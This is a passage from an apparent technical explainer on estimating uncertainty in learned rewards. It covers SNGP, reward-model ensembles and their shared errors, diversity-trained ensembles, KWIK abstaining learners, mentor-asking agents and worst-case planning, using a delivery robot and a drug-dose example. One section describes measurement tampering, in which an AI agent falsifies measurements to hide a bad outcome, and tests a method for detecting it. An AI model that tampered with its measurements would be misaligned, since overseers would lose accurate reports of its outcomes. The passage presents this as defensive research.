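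ΦᵀH⁻¹Φ, where H = I + Σ p(1 − p)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ

for a classifier with two classes, where p is the predicted probability of one class for the training example. After training, the algorithm needs just one pass through the data to compute H.

An ordinary linear layer can be confident far from the data because a distant input's feature vector may be a longer version of the training feature vectors. The cosine feature vectors all have a length of about 1, and a distant input's vector is nearly at right angles to those of the training data, so the variance of its prediction stays close to the prior variance.

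A true squared-exponential Gaussian process has infinitely many directions, but this layer has only 1,024. With enough varied data, the layer gains precision in all of them, and its variance shrinks even for distant inputs. Liu and colleagues cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to support their approximation, and the same theorem implies that the variance will shrink this way if the data cover every direction.

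The length scale is always 1 in the space of h, but the effective length scale for the original inputs depends on how much the network stretches or shrinks distances. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the effective length scale could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1,000.

### How well SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a single ordinary network and with an ensemble of ten. They trained one group of networks to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and also tested it on photographs of house numbers and photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. They trained another group to recognize which of 150 services a chatbot user wanted, and also tested it on requests that fitted none of those services. The detection scores in the table are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means the uncertainty perfectly separates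 unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Measure | One ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 72.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Detecting house numbers | 0.781 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.835 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| Detecting requests outside the 150 services | 0.757 | 0.880 | 0.862 |
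| Milliseconds per photograph | 3.9 | 6.3 | 38.1 |

SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the ensemble and took about a sixth of the time per photograph, but the ensemble classified corrupted photographs more accurately. For the photographs, Liu and colleagues used a measure of uncertainty that they had found to favour distance-aware models, so the ensemble might have done better with another measure.

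Both changes to the network improved detection. With the Gaussian process layer alone, the detection score was 0.887 for CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.831 for chatbot requests. Adding spectral normalization raised these to 0.905 and 0.880, which suggests that feature collapse was a moderate problem on these tasks.

A survey from July 2026 places SNGP a little below ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate methods as low, medium or high at recognizing unfamiliar inputs:

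| Method | Rating on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer on an ordinary network | Low |
| SNGP | Medium to high |
| DUQ, DDU and DUE | High |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | High |

DUQ, DDU and DUE are related methods that also need only one network. They measure how far an input's features are from the training features, or how common such features were in training. The ratings are qualitative, and the evidence comes from studies with different networks and data. The rating for SNGP rests mainly on Liu and colleagues' own experiments, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP as matching an ensemble. The low rating for an ordinary Bayesian last layer is more informative for reward learning, because Bayesian reward extrapolation puts the same kind of layer on frozen features.

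### From classifiers to rewards

Liu and colleagues developed and tested SNGP for classification, but it would need little change to predict rewards. A comparison between two answers is a classification with two outcomes, so a reward model could replace Φ in the formula for H with the difference between the answers' random features, Φ⁺ − Φ⁻. This would give the Bradley-Terry version of the variance formula, with features that keep predictions uncertain for answers far from the training data.

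Good results on photographs and chatbot requests, however, would not guarantee good results for rewards. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and a request outside the 150 services is usually about a different subject. But two answers with very different rewards can be almost identical. Suppose a reward model has learned from many comparisons that people like a medical answer recommending 5 milligrams of a drug, and it then scores the same answer with 50 milligrams. As in the binary world, a tiny change in the input reverses the reward. A network that preserves distances between texts as written keeps the two answers close together, so the Gaussian process layer gives the dangerous one nearly the same score and confidence as the safe one.

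## The case for disagreement among trained models

A Gaussian process works only if someone chooses a suitable measure of distance between states, which can be hard, as with the two medical answers that differ only in their dose. A designer can avoid this choice by training many reward networks separately on the same ratings until they all fit about equally well. If the networks then give a new state very different rewards, the ratings are compatible with several rewards for that state, and the designer can treat the spread as epistemic uncertainty.

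Each member of such an ensemble approximates one draw from the posterior, and how well it does so depends on what makes the members differ.

### What makes the members differ

For a linear reward, an ensemble can match the posterior exactly. Each member gets its own copy of the ratings, with fresh noise εᵢ of variance 1 added to each, and its own random weights w₀ drawn from the prior. Training then finds the weights w that minimize

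Σ(yᵢ + εᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + |w − w₀|²

The solution is w = H⁻¹(Σφᵢ(yᵢ + εᵢ) + w₀), where H is the matrix from the variance formula. The added noise εᵢ and the random weights w₀ give the sum in brackets covariance Σφᵢφᵢᵀ + I, which is H. The members' weights therefore have covariance H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance, and their average is the posterior mean.

The table shows the delivery robots' predictions when the members differ in only one of these ways. In the first row, each member trains on a random sample of the 100 ratings, drawn with replacement (the bootstrap), and its weights start at zero. In the second, all members train on the same ratings but start from random weights, with no pull towards zero or w₀.

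| What differs between members | Familiar trip | Unseen feature (grass) | Broken correlation (unlit street) | Farther value (fast trip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled ratings | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 5.00 ± 0.50 |
| Starting weights | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 1.00 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Added noise and prior weights | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.00 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 4.95 ± 0.50 |

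An ensemble that relies on resampling is as confident about grass as about a path, even though the robot has never crossed grass. Random starting weights preserve the uncertainty about grass because no rating ever changes the weight on grass, but they don't capture the uncertainty caused by noisy ratings.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that bootstrap sampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. To provide one, they add a fixed random network to each ensemble member. Training doesn't change this network, so the member's trainable network learns whatever makes the sum of the two fit the data. In new states, nothing forces the trainable network to cancel the fixed one, so the members can make different predictions.

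The members of most neural network ensembles differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Order doesn't affect the final weights in the linear example, but many settings of a large network fit the data equally well, and order can affect which one training reaches. The resulting ensemble is only roughly a posterior, and nobody has written down its prior, which depends on the network's design and the training process. Still, in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten language-model reward models trained independently on the same data gave substantially different rewards to the same answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses such differences to detect unfamiliar answers.

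A larger ensemble is also less likely to miss a possible harm. If models that predict a plan will be harmful make up 10% of the posterior probability, five draws have a 59% chance of including none of them, while twenty draws have a 12% chance.

### Digits, clothes and letters

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an ensemble can make an agent careful without being told which actions are safe. The agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which can be thought of as asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent is tested on 10,000 images of clothing and 20,800 images of letters. The experimenters define no rewards for these images, so they can measure how often the agent asks for help but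 not whether asking is the right choice.

With a single reward network, the agent asks for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. The network predicts a reward for each of the ten digits, and the agent guesses if even one prediction exceeds 0.25.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore trained 2,000 networks, each with its own starting weights and order of examples. Their planning method, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization, improves a policy in rounds. Each round takes N networks from the ensemble and calculates the total reward each one predicts for the current policy. It then averages the rewards from the k networks with the lowest totals and shifts the policy towards actions that would do better under that average. With N = 20, a hundred rounds use all 2,000 networks. The resulting policy approximately maximizes its average reward over the worst k/N of the posterior. The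 most cautious setting tested was 1-of-20.

The method was run both with one plan for all the unfamiliar images and with a separate plan for each image. The table shows how often the agent asked for help.

| Images | One network | 1-of-20, all images together | 1-of-20, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The caution had little downside on familiar kinds of input. On new images of digits, every policy was right 96% to 99% of the time, and the most cautious policy asked for help on about 2% of the images when it planned for one image at a time.

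#### Why planning for one image is more cautious

The two ways of planning use the same networks but select different ones as the worst. When the agent plans for a single boot, the method selects the network that predicts the lowest reward for that boot. For all 10,000 images of clothing, it selects the network with the lowest total predicted reward, which may still predict quite a high reward for any particular boot.

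For example, suppose 20 networks' predictions for the agent's best guess about a boot are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The lowest of the 20 predictions is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or −0.25, so the agent prefers the certain reward of 0.25. When the agent plans for all images together, it uses the network with the lowest total. That network's prediction for this boot will also tend to be low only if its predictions for different images tend to be low together. If the correlation between predictions for any two images is 0.1, the selected network predicts 0.26 for the boot on average, and the agent guesses. With no correlation, the selected network predicts almost 0.5.

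Planning for all images together makes sense when a gain on one image can make up for a loss on another. If a mistake in one state could do permanent damage, the robot needs the more cautious separate plans. These also take more computation, because the method has to find the worst networks again for every state.

#### Letters that look like digits

Most of the letters on which the cautious agent did not ask for help look like digits, such as O, S, I, L and Z. All the networks have learned that a round outline is a zero, so they all classify the letter O as a zero. The drawing may contain nothing that distinguishes the two. If so, the difference is unrecorded, as with the delivery robot's trip past the sleeping baby, and no ensemble can detect it.

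### Where the caution comes from

The agent asks for help because the networks disagree about the digits but agree about the reward for asking. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that the networks agree because this reward is always 0.25 in training. If training favours small weights, as it often does, every network shrinks the weights that lead to this prediction towards zero and relies on a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 for any image.

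The ensemble's confidence about asking is also an extrapolation, since the data don't include the reward for asking when the image is a boot. If asking about clothing carried a heavy penalty, the networks would agree on the wrong reward, and an agent that planned with the lowest of their predictions would incur the penalty repeatedly.

Two variations show that the method doesn't depend on one action that is always safe. In the first, the agent can't ask for help, and naming digit a earns a reward of a + 1 if it is right and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A random guess has an expected reward of −0.1 for every digit, but the possible gains and losses grow with the digit, from +1 or −0.22 for naming 0 to +10 or −1.22 for naming 9. On clothing, the cautious policies systematically named lower digits. In the second variation, the input shows whether help is available, and asking earns 0.05 if it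 is and −1.22 if it isn't. The cautious policies asked much more often on clothing when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and named low digits instead.

The amount of training data had a less straightforward effect. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, lowering k did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking gives a steady reward. With 10%, lowering k did make it more cautious, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. This suggests that the other 54,000 digits made the networks agree more about clothing, even though digits contain no information about clothing. But the networks trained on 10% of the data also went through about four times as many training updates, so the difference may not be due to the amount of data alone.

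#### Obstacles on the road

The last task requires planning ahead. A car drives along two lanes with a ditch on either side. It earns 1 point for each space forward, loses 2 points for each ditch space it crosses, and loses points equal to twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the test, they also appear on the road, and at full speed the car travels one space farther than the driver can see.

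When the car used the ensemble's average reward, it almost always drove at full speed. With smaller values of k, it drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Obstacles and ditches had always appeared together in training, but this correlation did not hold in the test. Some of the 2,000 networks had learned to penalize obstacles wherever they appear, and the cautious policies took those networks' penalties into account. If every network had learned to penalize only obstacles in ditches, lowering k would not have had this effect.

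Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that with more rounds the method approaches the best policy for its measure of risk, and that the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions. The method also keeps a table with a separate entry for each state and evaluates every policy exactly, so as it stands it applies only to small problems. The later plant-watering experiments replaced the table with a neural network. Training the networks for each image experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor.

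### When every member makes the same mistake

All these results depend on the members disagreeing where the data don't determine the correct prediction. Members with the same design, features or pretraining may extrapolate in the same way. In the medical example, a hundred reward networks could all learn that people like answers that recommend the drug, without learning to take the dose into account. They would then all give the answer with 50 milligrams a high reward.

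Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how this affects the spread. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u of its own, all independent of one another. For J members,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared difference between a member's score and the ensemble's mean score. The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. If c has a standard deviation of 2 and u has one of 0.2, five networks typically differ from their average by 0.18, but the average itself is typically wrong by 2. With 2,000 networks, those figures are 0.20 and 2.

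If the trained reward models were draws from an accurate posterior, the true reward would behave like one more draw, so the error of their average would usually be about as large as their disagreement. When the models share an error much larger than their disagreement, they are not a fair sample of the reward functions that fit the data.

Analyzing the scores from an ensemble's members cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every member scores an answer 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better and the members had made no shared error. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a person's rating of that answer.

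Adding members to an ensemble is of limited use when their errors are correlated. If the errors of J members all have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the members reduces the error as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. At ρ = 0.1, averaging 2,000 networks reduces the error about as much as averaging 10 independent ones. For language models, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may share a bias, in which case a larger ensemble converges to that bias.

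Members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained classifiers to tell water birds from land birds using only photographs of water birds on water and land birds on land, so a classifier could get every training image right by looking at either the bird or the background. When tested on all four combinations of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks was only 34.8% accurate on its worst combination. Picking the better member using labeled test images raised this only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to rely on the bird. Lee and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that works, even when they start from different weights.

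### Training the members to disagree

One response is to train the models to disagree. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis, which needs unlabeled examples from the new setting. For the delivery robot, these could be sensor recordings from streets the owner has never rated, and she wouldn't have to know what was in them.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which must predict the labels on the training data. On the unlabeled data, training pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a head that always gives the reverse of another's answer uses the same feature. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. On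 the bird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst combination to 82.4%.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second has to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabeled data. For two classes, the penalty on one example is

−log(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

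where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first network gives to the two classes, and q₁ and q₂ are the second network's. If both networks give one class a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.7. If the second gives that class only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.2.

To measure uncertainty, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five kinds of photograph, used five other kinds as unlabeled data, and tested the ensembles on a third collection. The ordinary ensemble often gave one class a probability above 0.9, although the photographs belonged to none of its classes. The D-BAT ensemble's highest probability for a photograph was usually below 0.7. On familiar photographs, the D-BAT ensemble was 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. In another test, with handwritten zeros and ones, the ordinary ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between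 the two classes, while the D-BAT ensemble was also uncertain far from it.

#### How much depends on the unlabeled examples

These methods require choosing unlabeled examples instead of a distance. The robot needs recordings that resemble the places where it will later be uncertain, and an unexpected state may resemble none of them. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, the digit and the vehicle always matched, and an ordinary network learned only the digit, so it was 50% accurate when the two no longer matched. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabeled images of the same kind as the test images, and 58.0% when the unlabeled photographs showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats.

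The proportion of unlabeled examples on which the two explanations differ also matters. On a paved, lit street, a head that uses paving and one that uses lights should both predict a good trip. D-BAT penalizes that agreement, so it works best when the explanations differ on every unlabeled example, while DivDis works best when they differ on half. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion was wrong for the method. Using the second-best network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two members brought no meaningful improvement, so the networks' shared tendencies still matter when they are trained to disagree.

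In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) make the disagreement selective. The designer states a minimum fraction of the unlabeled examples on which the explanations should differ. The method then trains the heads to differ more confidently only on the examples where they already differ most. It did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the stated fraction was at or slightly below the true one, but did poorly when the fraction was too high.

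#### A test close to reward learning

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem that resembles learning a reward. In measurement tampering, an AI agent's work produces several measurements of whether the outcome was good, and the agent may falsify them to hide a bad one. The training data come from cases where the measurements are accurate, so a good outcome and good measurements always occur together. In the new cases, the measurements are sometimes good when the outcome is bad. A reward model that learned only to predict good measurements would give these tampered cases a high reward.

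ACE trains one head to follow the measurements and another to disagree with it by predicting a bad outcome in some of the new cases. Without any measurements from the new cases, ACE distinguished real from faked successes on one of two benchmarks almost as well as the best existing method, which looks for traces of tampering. On the other benchmark, it came second to that method, also without measurements from the new cases. The setting favoured ACE, however, because about 10% of the cases were faked successes, which matched the designer's minimum.

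A reward model trained on comparisons could use the same approach. The unlabeled data could include pairs of medical answers that differ only in the dose. One head might then continue to give high scores to any answer that recommends the drug, while another learned to take the dose into account. But Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may perform well on the labeled data and still disagree because of irrelevant features. In this example, the heads could differ over the length of the answer.

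Pagliardini and colleagues describe a related failure. When new examples are easy to tell from old ones, the second network can learn to recognize a new example and reverse the first network's answer, without learning another explanation of the training data. The delivery robot's networks would then disagree about every street that looks new, including harmless ones, and the robot would ask its owner about nearly all of them.

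## The case for abstaining, assuming the worst or asking

Better features, extra candidate rewards, distances and ensembles are all ways of making a posterior wide in the right places. Another line of work is about what a machine should do when its data don't settle an answer. It could decline to answer, plan for the worst outcome the data allow, or ask someone. If one of these rules worked well enough, the machine could be safe in new states even if its posterior weren't wide in the right places.

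### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes the KWIK framework, in which a learner may answer "I don't know". The learner starts with a set of candidate functions that contains the true one. At each step it receives an input and either predicts the output or abstains. A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the true value, and the probability of failure may be at most δ. When the learner abstains, it observes the correct output, sometimes with noise. The framework limits the total number of abstentions, since a learner could otherwise avoid every mistake by never answering.

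These guarantees must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs, so new inputs don't have to resemble old ones. They therefore suit a machine whose actions determine which states it reaches.

For a linear reward without noise, the learner keeps a list of the states whose rewards it has observed. When it meets a new state, it checks whether the state's features are a weighted sum of the features of the listed states. If they are, the same weighted sum of the observed rewards gives the new reward exactly, whatever the reward's true weights are. Otherwise the learner abstains and adds the state to the list. Each state added this way has a feature vector that is linearly independent of those already listed. With d features, at most d vectors can be linearly independent, so the learner abstains at most d times.

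Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent looking for the lowest-cost route of three. Each stretch of road has three features, and its cost is their weighted sum. The true weights are (1,2,0), but the agent doesn't know them. All three routes include four stretches with features (1,1,1). The top route adds two stretches with (0,0,1), the middle route adds one with (1,0,0), and the bottom route adds one with (0,1,1) and one with (0,0,0).

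After one trip along the middle route, the agent has observed that (1,1,1) costs 3 and (1,0,0) costs 1. The weights (1,1,1) fit these data and predict costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the top, middle and bottom routes. An agent that relies on this fit will take the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A KWIK agent can subtract (1,0,0) from (1,1,1) to find that (0,1,1) costs 2, and therefore that the bottom route costs 14. It can't construct (0,0,1) from the vectors it has observed, so it treats the cost of the top route as unknown.

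The agent then assumes that the unknown stretches have zero cost, tries the top route and finds that it has the lowest cost. Li and colleagues developed the framework for efficient exploration, where this assumption is useful. A robot that followed the same rule would drive onto lava to learn the cost of crossing it. A KWIK learner recognizes when it can't make an accurate prediction, but a designer still has to decide what the machine does in those cases.

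### The delivery robot without a prior

Suppose the delivery robots' ratings contain no noise and every past trip had a reward of 1. The table shows how the linear KWIK learner responds to each kind of novelty.

| Kind of state | Features of past trips | Features of new state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen feature (grass) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Abstains |
| Broken correlation (unlit street) | (1,1) | (1,0) | Abstains |
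| Farther value (fast trip) | (1,0) | (5,0) | 5 |
| Unrecorded difference (sleeping baby) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |

The learner needs no prior to abstain in the two cases where the posterior stayed wide after more data. A Bayesian robot would cross grass confidently if its designer had given grass a narrow prior, but this learner abstains on grass whatever the designer expected. In the other two cases, it makes the same mistakes as a robot that relies on the posterior, and the owner would rate both trips −5.

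Noise makes the learner abstain more often. Under Li and colleagues' bound, the learner abstains 185 times to estimate what share of people prefer A to B within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a noisy linear function, their limit grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error ε allows sixteen times as many abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), a survey of abstaining learners, cites a limit of roughly d/ε² for inputs that don't depend on the learner's actions.

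### When the learner almost never answers

If the set of candidates is finite and the data contain no noise, the learner can keep every candidate that fits the data, like an ensemble, and answer only when they all agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner always abstains fewer times than there are candidates.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict whether a given group of customers will fight. One customer starts fights and another prevents them. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorized each group's result might have to abstain 1,024 times.

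Other sets of candidates offer no such shortcut. Suppose a robot has 20 yes-or-no features and exactly one combination of them is harmful. Each harmless example rules out only one of the 1,048,576 combinations. As Balsubramani explains, a learner may have to see all but one of the combinations before it can be sure which is harmful. A learner that always predicts "harmless" makes only one mistake. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which an output is true only when several of n yes-or-no features all have the right values. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

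Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study learners that are allowed a few mistakes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. According to Balsubramani, their method makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) times, where |H| is the number of candidates. For the robot with 20 features, allowing one mistake lowers the limit on abstentions from about a million to 2,048, and allowing three lowers it to 128. Allowing mistakes is worthwhile if the worst one would damage a lawn, but not if it would send the robot into lava.

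### A guarantee that needs the right model

Answers are guaranteed to be accurate only if the true reward is among the candidates. The learner is wrong about the fast trip because the owner's true reward for speed does not follow a straight line.

Abstaining also gives such a learner little chance to discover the error. Li and colleagues want the limit on abstentions to hold even when the truth lies outside the set, although the answers may then be inaccurate. The robot with two features can abstain only twice. Once it has seen one trip on a path and one across grass, it answers every later question. Because it observes rewards only when it abstains, it never receives another rating that could contradict its model.

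Li and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), Szita and Szepesvári extend the framework to models that can only approximate the truth. They find that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that with linear candidates, the number of labels a person has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of features.

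Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK as a partial answer to the wider problem of inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system should recognize when its training data leave the right answer open, and ask a person only then. They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training photographs, every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness. They also relate a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to recognize insects on microscope slides. The classifier relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made.

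A KWIK learner with one hypothesis based on tank type and another based on brightness would abstain when shown an American tank in sunshine. A Bayesian classifier would also become uncertain if one of its variables represented how much brightness matters. Both methods need the right hypotheses or variables to be included, which Taylor and colleagues consider difficult in practice. They want a learner that also detects when none of its hypotheses can explain the data well. When they wrote, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what guarantees were possible for a richer set such as neural networks.

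### Asking a mentor about distant inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of candidate rewards with a mentor and a measure of distance. In its model, the payoff of each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, so the agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs. A small average risk isn't enough. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

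The agent never observes these probabilities. It can only ask the mentor, who shows it what to do with the current input. To learn anything about other inputs, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action for input x′ is used for input x instead, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × distance between x and x′

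for some constant L. If a doctor may safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably safe to ignore too.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often can in general be almost certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor never would. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a set that an ordinary learner could learn from examples when mistakes do little harm. If it then asks about inputs far from those it knows and uses an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest, its total shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero, as can the fraction of steps on which it asks.

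This agent doesn't need a prior over worlds or even the value of L, but it still needs a distance measure that reflects differences in danger. The two medical answers that differ only in their dose are close in wording, so a distance based on wording would satisfy the assumption only if L were very large, and the assumption would then rule out almost nothing.

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations has some experimental support. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* reports that asking consistently improved agents' performance in CoinRun, the game in which running right and reaching the coin are hard to tell apart.

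### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also act while it is unsure, as long as it chooses actions that would turn out acceptably under every plausible hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter (2020) design such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Each hypothesis is a world-model that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far.

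The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds β. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the policy for which this is highest. Suppose five world-models have posterior probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%. The agent keeps the first three if β = 0.9 and the first four if β = 0.98.

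Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can hand decisions to a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It hands over the decision if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over a decision falls to zero.

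#### The theorem on unprecedented events

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(E)

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor may. Here w(E) is the prior probability of a particular world-model, which matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

As long as E hasn't happened, this model predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and an action that causes E is worth zero under it. The agent then prefers some other action or, if every option has a worst case of zero, hands over to the mentor. The designer doesn't have to describe E or know that it could happen.

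If w(E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. An agent this pessimistic also has to consider many other imagined disasters with a similar prior probability. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to do something good.

Cohen and Hutter's agent still does more than imitate its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

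#### What the theorem assumes

The agent's set of world-models has to include the true world and a version of it that turns bad after E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can compute within certain time and memory limits. This set is so large that the calculation is intractable, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

A small set of candidate reward functions makes the calculation easy but removes the guarantee. The delivery robot's linear model includes no candidate in which ordinary trips are good and fast trips are bad. As a result, even a planner that assumes a reward two standard deviations below the mean expects about 4.0 from the fast trip and takes it.

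The event also has to be one that a program could recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, so waking a baby doesn't count if no sensor detects it. Cohen and Hutter's agent observes a reward at every step, but a machine that learns from people's ratings usually has to act without seeing the true reward.

### What caution costs

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design would steer a robot away from a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If neither appeared in training, the posterior over each one's reward may have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the worst of ten sampled rewards will average about −1.5 for both. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

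#### The choice of zero

Worst-case planning has a less obvious problem. Suppose a robot can take a path or a track and considers two reward functions plausible. The first assigns 1 to the path and 2 to the track, and the second assigns 5 to the path and 4 to the track. Each option is better by 1 under one of the two functions.

| How the planner measures reward | Worst case for the path | Worst case for the track | Choice |
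|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 2 | Track |
| Relative to the path | 0 | −1 | Path |
| Relative to the track | −1 | 0 | Track |

Changing the reference point adds a constant to each reward function, which doesn't change which option scores higher under it. A planner that maximizes the average reward rates the two options equally in every row. But the worst-case planner stays with whichever option has a value of zero unless the alternative is better under every plausible reward function. Comparisons can't resolve this because they don't determine where zero lies.

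The designer therefore has to choose what the robot compares its plans with. In the appendix to "Inverse Reward Design", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try three reference points. If the starting state counts as zero reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average features from training count as zero reward, the robot tries to behave as it did in training. The third option compares each route with the other routes available under the same reward function.

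The training features worked best in their preliminary tests. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route like one it had taken before. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Staying still, for example, would be a sensible default for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a car on a motorway. Cohen and Hutter settle the choice by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent never observes a 0, so an imagined future with zero reward is worse than anything the agent has experienced.

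#### The worst step or the worst journey

The planner must also decide whether to apply the worst reward function to the whole route or to take the worst reward separately at each step. Suppose one candidate reward function gives sand 2 and gravel −1, and another gives sand −1 and gravel 2. A route with one step on each has a total reward of 1 under both candidates. Taking the worst reward at each step gives the route a total of −2, which neither candidate does.

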